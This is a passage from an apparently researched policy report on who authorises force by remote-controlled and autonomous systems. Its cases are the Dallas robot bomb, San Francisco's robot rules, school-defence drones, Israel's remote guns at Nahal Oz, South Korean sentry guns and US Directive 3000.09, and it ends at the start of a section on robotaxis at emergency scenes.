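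Officers steered the robot, watched through its camera and detonated the charge, so the robot made no decisions. Meanwhile, Gordon asked Johnson open-ended questions to keep him talking. Officers told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone, according to iNFOnews.ca, which cites interviews in The Dallas Morning News. The trick may make later sieges harder, because a gunman who remembers Dallas has good reason to shoot at any robot that approaches with a phone.

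Because the robot was remotely controlled, there was little doubt about who was responsible. Brown said publicly that the decision was his, and he could have called the robot back until the last moment. In January 2018 a grand jury, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a criminal charge, declined to charge the officers. The district attorney said in KFYO's *Grand jury clears Dallas police in 2016 sniper shooting* that the jurors had to decide whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances. They did not have to consider whether other police departments should copy the tactic. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported that the authorities were still withholding the transcripts of the negotiation. Without them, the public could not judge for itself whether talking had failed.

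Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accepted that remote force might be justified in such a case, but warned that police overuse whatever becomes easy and cheap. Officers often justify a shooting by the danger to themselves, but an officer steering a robot from behind cover is in much less danger, so killing a suspect this way has to be justified by the danger to someone else. In Dallas, officers were in a narrow corridor 30 feet from a man with a rifle, which makes Brown's decision easier to defend than a similar one against a gunman alone in a locked house.

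### San Francisco: approval on one Tuesday, a ban on the next

Dallas police had no rule on killing with a robot when they did it. California later passed Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), which requires police to get approval from their city's or county's governing body for equipment the law calls military. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance re* (2024) lists remotely piloted ground and air vehicles as the first category of this equipment. The governing body must review its approval every year, and police must hold a public meeting after each annual report, as the City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481* explains.

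San Francisco's police listed 17 robots under this law in 2022, most of them for bomb disposal. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the Board of Supervisors committee handling the policy, added a sentence to it forbidding the use of robots as force against any person. The police crossed it out, according to the SF Independent Journal, and proposed to allow deadly force with robots when lives were in imminent danger and the risk outweighed any other force option.

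On 29 November 2022 the board approved an amended version by 8 votes to 3. It still required an imminent risk to life. Officers also had to have tried other kinds of force or de-escalation, or to have considered them and concluded that they would not work. The second option weakened this condition by letting officers meet it without trying any alternative. The policy set a firmer limit by requiring approval from the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations.

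The San Francisco Police Department had no plans to fit guns to its robots. Its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) described a robot carrying an explosive charge to break into a building and "incapacitate or disorient" someone dangerous inside. The department classed such a charge as an intermediate use of force, or as a higher type if the person was seriously injured or died. But the person who authorises an explosion has to classify it beforehand, when nobody knows how it will end. In 2011 police in Tennessee used a robot to set off a tear gas grenade in a murder suspect's trailer, and the grenade started a fire. The suspect escaped, but he could have burned to death, even though police had chosen the grenade because it was unlikely to kill.

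Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022) reported that assistant chief David Lazar offered the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as an example of when police might need an armed robot. It was a poor example because the gunman fired from a hotel for about ten minutes, and the Dallas team took longer than that to make its plan. The tactic is much better suited to a long siege in which the gunman is still shooting. Lazar also stressed that trained officers would control the robots. Supervisor Matt Dorsey didn't want his city to become a "softer target" by adopting a limit that other large cities lacked.

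Opponents worried more about the officer's distance from the scene than about the machine's autonomy. Supervisor Hillary Ronen doubted that someone operating a robot could match the judgement of an officer at the scene, and thought that remote operation would remove the emotional weight of killing. "The tool begs to be used," she said. Supervisor Dean Preston expected police to use the robots disproportionately against Black and Latino residents. He also complained that the police had published the policy only three days before a hearing, although AB 481 requires 30 days.

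Ronen's point about distance can also support the other side. An officer who isn't in danger has more time to wait, and a robot's camera may show that the supposed gun is a phone. The whole country has had only one such killing, which is almost no evidence of whether distance makes officers more patient or less careful. San Francisco's police had owned a suitable robot for 11 years without using it this way, which is some evidence that they wouldn't use it casually and equally good evidence that they could do without it.

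A week of protest led the board to remove the lethal option on 6 December, by 8 votes to 3. The board then unanimously advanced the wider equipment policy with a ban included and sent the question of lethal robots back to committee. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reports that police across the bay in Oakland had wanted to arm robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition. San Francisco's ban took effect on 22 January 2023 as a single sentence in the San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 Use Policy* (2023): "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." That sentence, which also appears in the department's published *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, doesn't specify whether a charge meant only to disorient someone counts as deadly force.

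California amended AB 481's definition of military equipment in September 2024, as LAPD's *Assembly Bill 481* notes. The Florida and Georgia legislatures have since paid for drones that can use force inside schools. AB 481 would probably not stop a California school from hiring the same drone company, because the law governs police agencies and the drones' pilots are not police.

### Axon's Taser drone

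Axon was the first to propose putting such drones in schools. In June 2022, days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan for drones that could fire a Taser. Barrett (2022) describes a concept video in which the drones wait in school ceilings, inside housings like smoke detectors, until a remote pilot takes control. According to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*, Smith had earlier imagined a microphone that would launch the drone automatically when software recognised gunfire, but a person would decide when to fire.

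Axon had an ethics board of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), its members had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement. Nine of them, a majority, resigned on 6 June. They objected to the armed drones and to Axon's proposal to place cameras with live video around likely targets. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had influenced some of the company's earlier decisions. Smith replied that he had meant to start a public discussion, and Axon halted the project.

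The halt did not last. At an Axon conference in 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. Axon also bought a military drone maker and removed the old ethics board's reports from its website, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The resignations somewhat damaged Axon's reputation and perhaps delayed it, but an advisory board that a company appoints has no power to forbid a product. San Francisco's supervisors had that power, so their vote produced a rule.

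### Deltona High School: drones in the ceiling

By then another company had started working on the same idea. Justin Marston and Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL, launched Campus Guardian Angel in Texas in December 2023. Its drones, made by Marston's firm Mithril Defense, can spray pepper gel and ram people, but they carry no Taser. Marston took the idea from the small drones that Ukrainian soldiers use against Russian troops.

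In the summer of 2026, Deltona High School in Volusia County, Florida, became the first school to install the drones. It has 13 boxes of three drones each, or 39 in total, though a company employee told Tampa Bay 28 there were 40. The boxes are in places including the auditorium, the cafeteria, the gym and several classrooms, and this first installation was never meant to protect the whole school.

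Suppose a teacher at Deltona sees a man with a rifle outside the cafeteria. She presses a panic button, which alerts the company's operations centre in Austin, more than 1,000 miles away. A pilot there launches drones from the nearest box and controls them over the internet, using their cameras, the school's security cameras and a three-dimensional map of the building. Others on the team look for the gunman and talk to staff and police. Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* describes a team of 11, including four pilots and a commander who directs them.

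The drones first sound a siren, and the team orders the gunman to drop his gun and lie down. If he refuses, a pilot sprays him. If he continues, a pilot flies a drone into him. Marston described these steps in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025) and compared the drone's impact to being hit with a baseball bat. The company aims to respond within 5 seconds of the alert, reach the gunman within 15 and, within 60, incapacitate him or at least make it harder for him to shoot people.

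The company calls the drones non-lethal, which is optimistic for the last step. Yona, in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, describes a six-pound drone (about 2.7 kilograms) travelling at 60 miles an hour, or 26.8 metres a second. Its energy is:

½ × 2.7 × 26.8² ≈ 970 joules

At 50 miles an hour, the top indoor speed the company usually gives, the drone would have nearly 680 joules of kinetic energy. A baseball thrown at 90 miles an hour has about 120. Part of the drone's energy would go into breaking the drone, and a blow to the shoulder is less dangerous than one to the head, but a pilot who rams somebody should assume that it could kill. That risk may be acceptable against someone who is shooting children, but if the alarm is false, the pilot could kill an innocent person.

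Florida set aside $557,000 for schools in three districts, and Georgia about $550,000 for five schools. Each drone costs about $3,000, so the ones at Deltona would cost roughly $117,000 without the boxes or the staff. The company has changed its prices several times. In March 2026 it quoted about $8 per student a month, including installation, according to HPPR's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (2026). At that price, Deltona would pay about $163,000 a year for its 1,700 students. By May the company was quoting 50 cents per square foot a year to lease the equipment and the service, or 25 cents for the service alone if a school bought the drones.

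The other schools have been slower. The other two in Florida are Godby High in Leon County and Boyd Anderson High in Broward County. The company first expected all three Florida schools to be live by the end of March 2026, and later by August. A charter school in Colorado is paying for its own drones, and Georgia had yet to announce its five schools when Yona wrote. At least five schools were still not live in October, according to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026).

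### Permission that nobody has to wait for

Marston says the company will ask the police for permission before it uses force, but will not wait for an answer in an emergency. An alert about a gunman is always an emergency, so the exception could easily cover every case where the drones would use force. For the police, the arrangement works much like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless a person objects in time. Here a private company acts instead of a computer, and if it meets its 15-second target, a dispatcher would have a few seconds to object to something she cannot yet see.

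This reverses the order in Dallas and San Francisco, where a senior officer had to approve the force first. Brown could take hours because Johnson was trapped, but a gunman walking through a school may shoot someone every few seconds, and no police chief can assess him in that time. A sheriff could still give permission in advance by signing standing rules that set out which signs of an attack justify gel and which justify ramming. A pilot who followed them would be acting on a decision that a public official had made and could defend.

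School districts also have to decide what the drones may do. The state has chosen one of Broward's high schools for the trial, but Roebuck reports that the district says it has not authorised any specific capability. A box of drones in a school ceiling therefore doesn't mean that anyone has approved everything they can do. According to Yona, the company reportedly discussed adding Tasers and pellet guns, and the school refused because the weapons might hit the wrong person.

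A contract with a school does not give a drone racer in Texas the powers of a Florida police officer. American states generally allow a private person to use reasonable force to protect someone from an imminent attack, and this is probably the pilots' legal basis for using force. The pilot must reasonably believe that an attack is under way, so the rule fits a pilot who can see a man shooting at pupils much better than one who has only an alert and a blurred figure on a screen. Federal aviation rules add little, since the FAA does not regulate indoor flights.

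A bystander hit by a drone would normally sue under Florida law, because the injury happened there. Yona sees a possible claim against the school, which owes its pupils a duty of care and chose the system, but asks whether the school might have an immunity like that of the police. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they have violated a clearly established right. The company cannot count on this protection. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the US Supreme Court denied it to guards at a privately run prison, but in *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) the court granted it to a private lawyer whom a city had hired for an investigation. It is still unclear how a court would treat a drone pilot.

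A school could settle much of this in its contract by requiring the company to compensate any bystander its drones injure, whether or not the pilot was careless. Then an injured pupil would not have to prove which of 11 people in Austin made the mistake.

### Two commands in one corridor

The pilots act under the company's own commander. WYSO's *3 states are testing out drones* quotes Marston as saying that they fly "under the direction of our tactical teams", who speak to officers through an earpiece. In Marston's account the pilots are a second team, but Trevor Autrey, the deputy assigned to Deltona High, describes the drones as a tool for a deputy. He expects them to show him where the gunman is and distract the gunman if he has to confront him.

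The two descriptions are compatible until the deputy and the drones are in the same corridor. A strobe can dazzle the deputy too, and a siren can drown out his orders. If the gunman kneels and drops his rifle just as a pilot starts a ramming run, somebody has to call it off within about a second. The Volusia Sheriff's Office has trained with the pilots at the school, focusing on communication, according to Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?*. The simplest rule would be for the pilots in Austin to pull the drones back, without discussion, when any officer at the scene says one agreed word. The officer can see more, bears the physical risk and has public authority that the pilots lack.

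Identifying the attacker may be harder than sharing command. According to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, one member of the team has the job of finding the person with the gun. But Deltona also has guardians, Florida's name for school staff trained to carry guns against an attacker. In a shooting, a guardian in ordinary clothes would run towards the noise with a pistol, and a pilot in Texas could mistake him for the attacker. Guardians need a mark that is recognisable on camera, and the pilots need their names and photographs beforehand.

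### What fifteen seconds can buy

"Most mass shootings are over in two minutes," Marston said in Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026), while police take three to eight minutes to arrive. He argues that even drones that fail to stop a gunman might make him look up, run or shoot at them, which takes up time he could spend shooting people. Chris Curran, who studies education policy at the University of Florida, adds that a drone can enter a room first and spare an officer the risk.

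The claimed flight time is credible, because a drone flying at 30 miles an hour covers about 134 metres in 10 seconds and the boxes stand near the places they protect. Finding the right person in time is much less certain. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, that several teachers often press their buttons at once, and that by the time anyone works out where the gunman is, he may have moved to another part of the building. The drones also launch only after somebody raises the alarm. If that takes 40 seconds, a third of a two-minute shooting is over before the first box opens.

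Closed doors are another obstacle, because a person has to open them for the drones. Schools teach staff to lock classroom doors during an attack, and they should keep doing so. A gunman who shuts himself in a classroom with his victims may therefore be out of the drones' reach. The drones have a lance for breaking windows, but it does not work on glass covered with the protective film that schools fit to keep gunmen out.

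It is harder to test the drones in crowds. At Deltona's demonstration in May 2026, three drones circled a plastic dummy until an officer tackled it. The company has held exercises with a Texas school district and the FBI, and Marston says that in an early trial its drones overwhelmed three special forces soldiers playing the attackers. But no drone has yet been used against a real attacker. A Police1 reader who had watched the test videos noticed that they never showed corridors full of panicking children. Gel that misses a gunman in such a corridor would hit somebody else, possibly a child.

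Marston compares the drones with sprinklers, which once seemed excessive in schools and now help to make deaths by fire there extremely rare. The comparison is weak because a sprinkler that goes off by mistake only soaks the furniture, so it needs no judgement about whom to target. Its makers could also test it on real fires. Kenneth Trump, another school safety consultant, objects that a school is not a battlefield and that technology competes for money with staff who know the pupils. Dorn would first ask whether a school had done the things more likely to prevent deaths, such as practising its lockdown. Both arguments are good reasons for a school to spend on ordinary measures first, though neither proves that the drones would fail.

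The pilot schemes are very unlikely to settle the matter. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths between January and 21 May 2026, so suppose there are about 30 a year across some 100,000 public schools. If every school runs the same risk, the expected number of shootings a year at the eight schools in the Florida and Georgia trials is:

30 × 8 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0024

That is about one every 400 years. Schools will learn much more about false alarms from the trials, and the states should record every launch without an attacker, how long the team took to realise there was none, and whether a drone touched anyone. They could learn more from unannounced exercises in which actors fill the corridors, three teachers press their buttons in different wings, and one of the armed people is a guardian.

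False alarms also affect how many teams the company needs. King planned four teams for Texas because he found no record of four school attacks there at once. But the teams also have to answer false alarms, and one hoax spread through group chats could lead frightened teachers at ten schools to press their buttons in the same hour.

### What is automatic, and who wants more of it

Under Campus Guardian Angel's stated plan, people make every decision about force. Machines charge the drones, pass on the alert and transmit the video. A member of staff decides whether there is a threat, and pilots steer the drones and use them to spray and ram. The plans for armed robots differ more in who gives permission to use them than in who operates them.

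| | What starts it | Who steers | Who approves force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2016 | The police chief's order | A police officer | The police chief |
| San Francisco's first policy, 2022 | A risk to life that other means cannot end | A trained officer | One of three senior officers |
| Axon's concept, 2022 | A gunshot microphone or a pilot | A remote pilot | A human operator |
| Axon's aim, 2025 | A threat at a school | The drone itself | The police |
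| Campus Guardian Angel, 2026 | A staff member's alert | A company pilot | The company, which asks the police but will not wait |

According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview, *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing* (2025), Isner wants Taser drones that fly to a school gunman by themselves and aim with targeting software, while a police department keeps authority over when they fire. This would move the first three of the four stages to the machine and leave a person with a single yes-or-no decision. The officer would be under severe time pressure to approve a target that software had already chosen.

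The 15-second target creates the same pressure at Campus Guardian Angel. Pilots are expensive to keep on standby, and a link that runs more than 1,000 miles and depends on a school's wireless network can fail. One of the Police1 readers already preferred AI-controlled drones because they would react faster than a pilot. Federal money may also become available for expansion. In May 2026 a US House committee urged the Justice Department to let schools spend some federal safety grants on American-made, non-lethal drones, which the grants usually exclude.

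Automating the flight down a known corridor would be fairly safe, because it would give the pilot more time to look at the person at the end of it. Letting a camera launch the drones would be much riskier. Officials at Kenwood needed about two minutes to cancel a camera's alert over a boy's bag of crisps. If that alert had launched drones that kept to the company's timetable, they would have reached him within 15 seconds and might have sprayed or rammed him within 60.

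## Remote-controlled guns on the Gaza border fence

Since 2008 Israeli soldiers have been able to fire machine guns on the Gaza border by remote control. The army calls the system Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees, shoots". Its maker, the Israeli arms company Rafael, calls it Sentry Tech. The guns did not stop the attack of 7 October 2023, when some 3,000 attackers led by Hamas crossed the border, killed about 1,200 people and seized 251 hostages, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF probe finds it failed to properly respond*.

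*Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?* (Shachtman, 2009) describes the original plan, which put a heavy machine gun in each of several small concrete forts along the 60-kilometre border. Fibre-optic cable connected the guns to a remote operator station, and the army linked them with ground sensors and drones. In 2021 Israel completed a stronger barrier with an underground wall, a steel fence about six metres high, radar and hundreds of cameras.

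One of the control rooms was at Nahal Oz, a small base beside the border. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes soldiers there watching live video around the clock in a windowless room. They controlled a camera and a machine gun on a post a couple of miles away. The army calls these soldiers observers, and most are young women.

### From a sensor to a shot

If a ground sensor detects a man walking towards the fence at night, an observer points the nearest camera at him and decides whether he looks suspicious. She can send a patrol to meet him. If she wants to shoot, she needs an officer's authorisation and then aims and fires with a joystick, according to a 2010 article that Socialist Viewpoint republished. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Swedish peace research institute, reports that when Sentry Tech detects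 a person, it can only alert an operator. The operator can then warn the person over a loudspeaker before deciding whether to fire.

The machines therefore gather the information and move the gun, while people decide what the picture means and whether to shoot. On an ordinary night they have some time to decide, because a man who starts 300 metres from the fence and walks at 5 kilometres an hour needs more than three and a half minutes to reach it. The observer or the officer can call off the shot only until the gun fires.

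According to a Jerusalem Post report cited by JMCC, a Palestinian media centre, army observers used the guns in December 2009 to fire on four armed men near the northern end of the border, killed two and wounded a third, then directed a helicopter to the scene. By 2010 Israeli media believed that the guns had killed several dozen Palestinians, but the army refused to give a number.

Remote control was also supposed to protect the soldiers. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, said in the 2010 article that it let young women carry out missions without breaking a social taboo against risking their lives. But the control room at Nahal Oz was only 850 metres from the fence.

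### Thirty-eight minutes at Nahal Oz

The army released its inquiry into the battle for the base in March 2025. The times below come from Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* and Shoval's *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate* (2025), with a range where the two differ. The last two entries also appear in Israel National News.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.29 | Heavy fire hits the base and soldiers run to the shelters |
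| 6.31 | An observer sees attackers approaching the fence, and the sector commander warns all forces by radio |
| 6.33 | An observer reports the first explosion at the fence |
| 6.37–6.38 | An observer reports another breach, about a kilometre from the base |
| 6.42 | The observers' commander, Shir Eilat, tells all forces where the attackers and the Israeli units are |
| 6.45 | About 65 attackers have reached the base |
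| 7.05–7.08 | They break in |
| 7.08–7.09 | The observers begin the procedure for abandoning their posts |
| 7.41–7.43 | The first air strike hits a field near the base |
| 10.20 | Attackers take seven observers to Gaza |
| 12.00 | Attackers set fire to the command post with 22 people inside, and 15 die |

The attackers killed 53 of the 162 soldiers on the base and abducted ten. Ynet counts 16 observers among the dead, while The Times of Israel's *Many IDF posts on Gaza border failed inspections* gives 15. Ynet puts the number of attackers at about 250, but the three waves it describes, of 65, 50 and 100, add up to 215. JNS also gives 215, citing the same inquiry.

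Hamas had prepared for the guns. It sent drones against the Roeh-Yoreh positions at the start of the attack, blew up the machine gun on the roof of the post and "blinded" the system, according to Ynet's *'See-Shoot' firing system on the way to Israel Police*. Press reports in the first days also described drones hitting communications masts. But the observers at Nahal Oz could still see enough to report new breaches, and did so for about 38 minutes, until attackers reached their door.

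### Cut links, missing troops and unheeded warnings

The explanation engineers will find most familiar is that the system depended on a small number of vulnerable links and rooms. The gun, its camera and its cable could each fail, and the screens and their operators were in a single command post. Hamas had studied soldiers' social-media posts and, JNS reports, mapped the base's cameras, communications equipment and war room. The army had protected the command post against rockets and supplied a fire extinguisher, but had not protected it against a raid.

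Lost communications also weakened the defence away from the fence. Observers tried to ask a nearby outpost for mortar fire on a breach, but communication problems and fighting at the outpost prevented it. The crew of the first armed drone to arrive could not reach anyone on the ground to guide their fire, so they fired at the football pitch.

This explains well why the guns failed but only partly explains why the base fell. Commanders knew about the attack at 6.31, before the attackers had broken through the fence, and Shoval writes that consistent reports from the base kept the leadership informed of the crisis there. But commanders did not have enough soldiers in position to act on those reports.

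Only 81 of the 162 soldiers were combat troops. One sentry guarded the gate, and the team on call to defend the whole base had four members. The watchtowers were empty, with their machine guns in storage. Nobody had practised defending the base against a ground attack. Two tank crews reached their tanks, killed several attackers and then drove on towards the border, because they had been trained to expect the enemy in Gaza.

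There is very strong evidence of these troop shortages, but only circumstantial evidence for the common claim that trust in the barrier caused them. The claim is plausible because the army bought the guns partly to save troops. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF installs remote-controlled automatic fire system near Gaza* reported that the army could now fire near the fence without deploying soldiers there. But according to Ynet, the force was halved at weekends because soldiers wanted time at home and the general staff assumed attacks would come on weekdays. The investigators put most weight on the neglect of basic military routines.

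The army also had warnings. Observers who survived have said they reported Hamas training near the fence for months and that senior officers dismissed their reports. The inquiry into the battle did not examine those reports, though Ynet writes that the observers "clearly warned about the threat" and that the matter needs a separate investigation. The night before the attack, the brigade and the division discussed signs of a possible attack but, to protect intelligence sources, did not tell the battalions on the border. The battalions learned of damage to the fence at about 4 a.m. and responded by delaying the morning patrol.

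It is hard to know who discounted the observers' reports, or why, because the inquiry did not address this. Taking the reports seriously earlier could have helped more than any repair to the guns, because the army would have had time to bring in troops and move the observers. The best-documented reason the base fell is a shortage of troops, which the army had its best-documented chance to correct when the observers warned it. Better cables would have kept more guns firing but would not have added troops to protect the control room.

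### Should the guns have been able to fire alone?

Roeh-Yoreh needs a person to fire it, so a gun that loses its operator stops firing. The observers' posts in Nahal Oz were empty after about 7.09, and neither Ynet's nor Shoval's account of the inquiry mentions another room taking over their guns. One could conclude that the guns should have been able to keep firing without the observers.

A computer that could pick its own targets would have helped only where the gun and its camera were intact. It could not have fired a gun that a drone had blown up, or aimed one whose camera was blinded. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) observed that a stationary gun lets its designers ignore the communications problems of mobile robots. But an enemy also has years to locate a stationary gun and its cable, as Gaza showed.

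A gun that fired on its own would also have had to distinguish attackers from everyone else. During the morning, attackers drove hostages back to Gaza through the broken fence. Ynet reports that helicopter pilots saw a Humvee stolen from the base but held their fire because they suspected hostages were inside. A gun that treated anyone near the fence as an enemy would have fired on the hostages too.

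Most lost connections have nothing to do with an attack. In an invented example, an army has 20 guns, and each loses its connection for a few minutes once a month. A major attack comes once in ten years:

20 × 12 × 10 = 2,400 ordinary faults for every attack

If the guns switched to firing without an operator whenever they lost contact, they would make that switch 2,400 times with no attack under way. The people in front of them would include farmers and, fairly often, soldiers repairing the cable.

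Speed is a better argument for autonomy, because one observer cannot deal with a crowd, but an army can make her much faster without replacing her. If she needs 20 seconds to pick a target, get an officer's approval and fire, a working gun could engage 24 targets in the eight minutes between the breach at 6.37 and the attackers' arrival. If the officer approved fire across the whole sector once, and each target then took eight seconds, it could engage 60, which is close to the size of the first wave. The observer would still look at each target.

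Duplicate cables protect against accidents better than against attacks. If each of three cables fails by accident on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, all three fail together on one day in a million. But an attacker with a map can cut all three in the same minute, and if they all end in the same room, he only has to reach that room. A second control room, far from the border and able to take over every gun, would address both problems. So would a weapon that a soldier in a protected position nearby could fire by hand. The system should also treat lost contact as an alarm. If one tower loses contact, it probably has a fault, but if five lose contact within a minute, that is very strong evidence of an attack, and troops should set off at once.

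### South Korea's sentry gun and the disputed mode

The SGR-A1, which the South Korean firm Samsung Techwin built for the border with North Korea, is the usual example of a gun that can fire by itself. It uses cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software to find people up to two miles away by day. It can order an intruder to stop and recognise raised hands as surrender. Its machine gun has a range of 800 metres.

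Whether the robot can also choose to fire is disputed. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, cites reports he considers reliable that it can fire without waiting for approval, with a human on the loop. A study for the US Office of Naval Research says it has an autonomous function, and many news outlets have repeated the claim. Velez-Green also cites the leader of Samsung's design team, who said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make that decision.

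Samsung denied that the gun could fire on its own. It said in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. SIPRI describes a gun that alerts people and needs at least an operator and a commander. The word "should" is weak evidence of a hidden mode, since a designer might say the same about a gun that cannot fire alone. But Velez-Green is right that Samsung and the South Korean government had reason to deny such a mode if it existed. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the gun has an autonomous mode, and Velez-Green accepts that nobody can be sure.

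The record is clearer for another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to detect, question, warn and shoot people without human help. Customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password and fire manually. SIPRI reported in 2017 that, according to the company, every user had chosen that mode. The fully autonomous mode remained available, so human control depended on a setting that could be changed. StrategyPage (2020) writes that the company and the South Korean military tested the autonomous mode extensively.

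Velez-Green argues that self-firing guns could prevent a war by making an invasion more likely to fail. Waves of attackers might overwhelm operators who have to approve every shot, and South Korea's defenders need to hold a 250-kilometre line until help arrives. He accepts that the gun cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so he proposes using it only where there are no civilians, as in the heavily fortified zone between the two Koreas. Samsung programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any human there as an enemy. SIPRI reports that some lawyers consider a fully autonomous sentry gun unlawful anywhere, while others would allow it in such a zone.

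The Gaza border does not meet Velez-Green's condition, because civilians live and farm near both sides of it. His safeguards also depend on the connection that Hamas attacked. An operator can stop the gun remotely by sending it a signal, which Velez-Green calls a "soft kill". If the connection fails, the signal can't arrive, and a gun with a human on the loop becomes one with no human control. The remaining option is a "hard kill", a switch on the gun that somebody would have to reach while it was shooting at people.

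### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has had a written policy on such weapons since 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which binds only American forces. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this can mean judgement about when, where and how to use the weapon, without manual control of each shot. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

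The directive requires testers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. A sentry gun that had lost its connection could not ask, so it would have to stop once it could no longer keep to those limits. The 2012 text also barred remotely controlled weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost communications.

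Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision exempts some supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, but only if they target equipment. A gun that chose which people to shoot would therefore need the full review, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this waiver a significant loophole. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

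The original directive listed "communications degradation" among the causes of unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the directive came out. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the main attraction of autonomous weapons is that they can operate without communications.

The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently announced no new version by early December, which leaves the 2023 text in force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would keep a hurried rewrite from endangering American and allied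 troops.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop, but the directive doesn't require this. Other military guidance is already moving away from having a human in the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a targeting manual revised in April 2026 describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which in control-room terms puts the person on the loop rather than in it.

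### Who answers, and where the guns are going

The army can easily identify the officer who authorises a shot from Roeh-Yoreh. People outside the army have much less information, because it would not say how many people the guns had killed. A family in Gaza may have no way to learn which officer approved a shot or what the observer saw.

Responsibility for the failure at Nahal Oz is also unsettled. The colonel who led the inquiry recommended personal measures against senior officers, possibly including dismissal. The outgoing chief of staff left the decision to his successor. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had repeatedly resisted calls for a state commission, which could have examined the warnings and the politicians' decisions as well as the battle. People close to a failed system often become scapegoats, but the observers did not. The inquiry praised their composure and recommended citations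 for several soldiers.

The investigation's main lessons, as Ynet lists them, concern people. The investigators want to keep a minimum force at each outpost at all times and to stop several units sharing bases, where soldiers did not know one another. They do not propose letting the guns fire by themselves. According to Ynet's later report on Roeh-Yoreh, observers still operate the guns near Gaza by remote control.

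The guns are spreading beyond the Gaza border. In 2022 the army began testing remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank, one of them overlooking the Al Arub refugee camp. Soldiers in a guard tower there fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, and the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) quotes a shopkeeper who keeps his windows shut because of the gas. The Israeli police now plan to buy three Roeh-Yoreh systems to counter drone smuggling in border areas. Officials are also considering using the guns against Palestinians who cross the security fence near Jerusalem, many of whom are looking for work. An operator there would need much better grounds for shooting than a person's presence at the fence.

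## Driverless cars at emergency scenes: who may give the machine orders

Unlike the Israeli observers, who controlled their own army's guns, a firefighter who finds a robotaxi parked across a hydrant is dealing with a private company's machine, which receives guidance from that company's control room. California law has required someone there to answer her within a set time only since 1 July 2026.

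Most of the evidence comes from San Francisco, where the main operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google.

### How a robotaxi reads a closed street

A robotaxi builds a picture of the road from its sensors, compares it with a stored map and plans a path. A car could drive through police tape with hardly a scratch, so the software has to recognise that the tape means "do not cross". A fire hose looks like a low bump, but a car that stops on it can cut off the crew's water. A siren means that the car should make way, often before the fire engine is in view. An officer's raised hand overrules a green light but a pedestrian's does not, so the software has to work out who is giving a signal as well as what it means.

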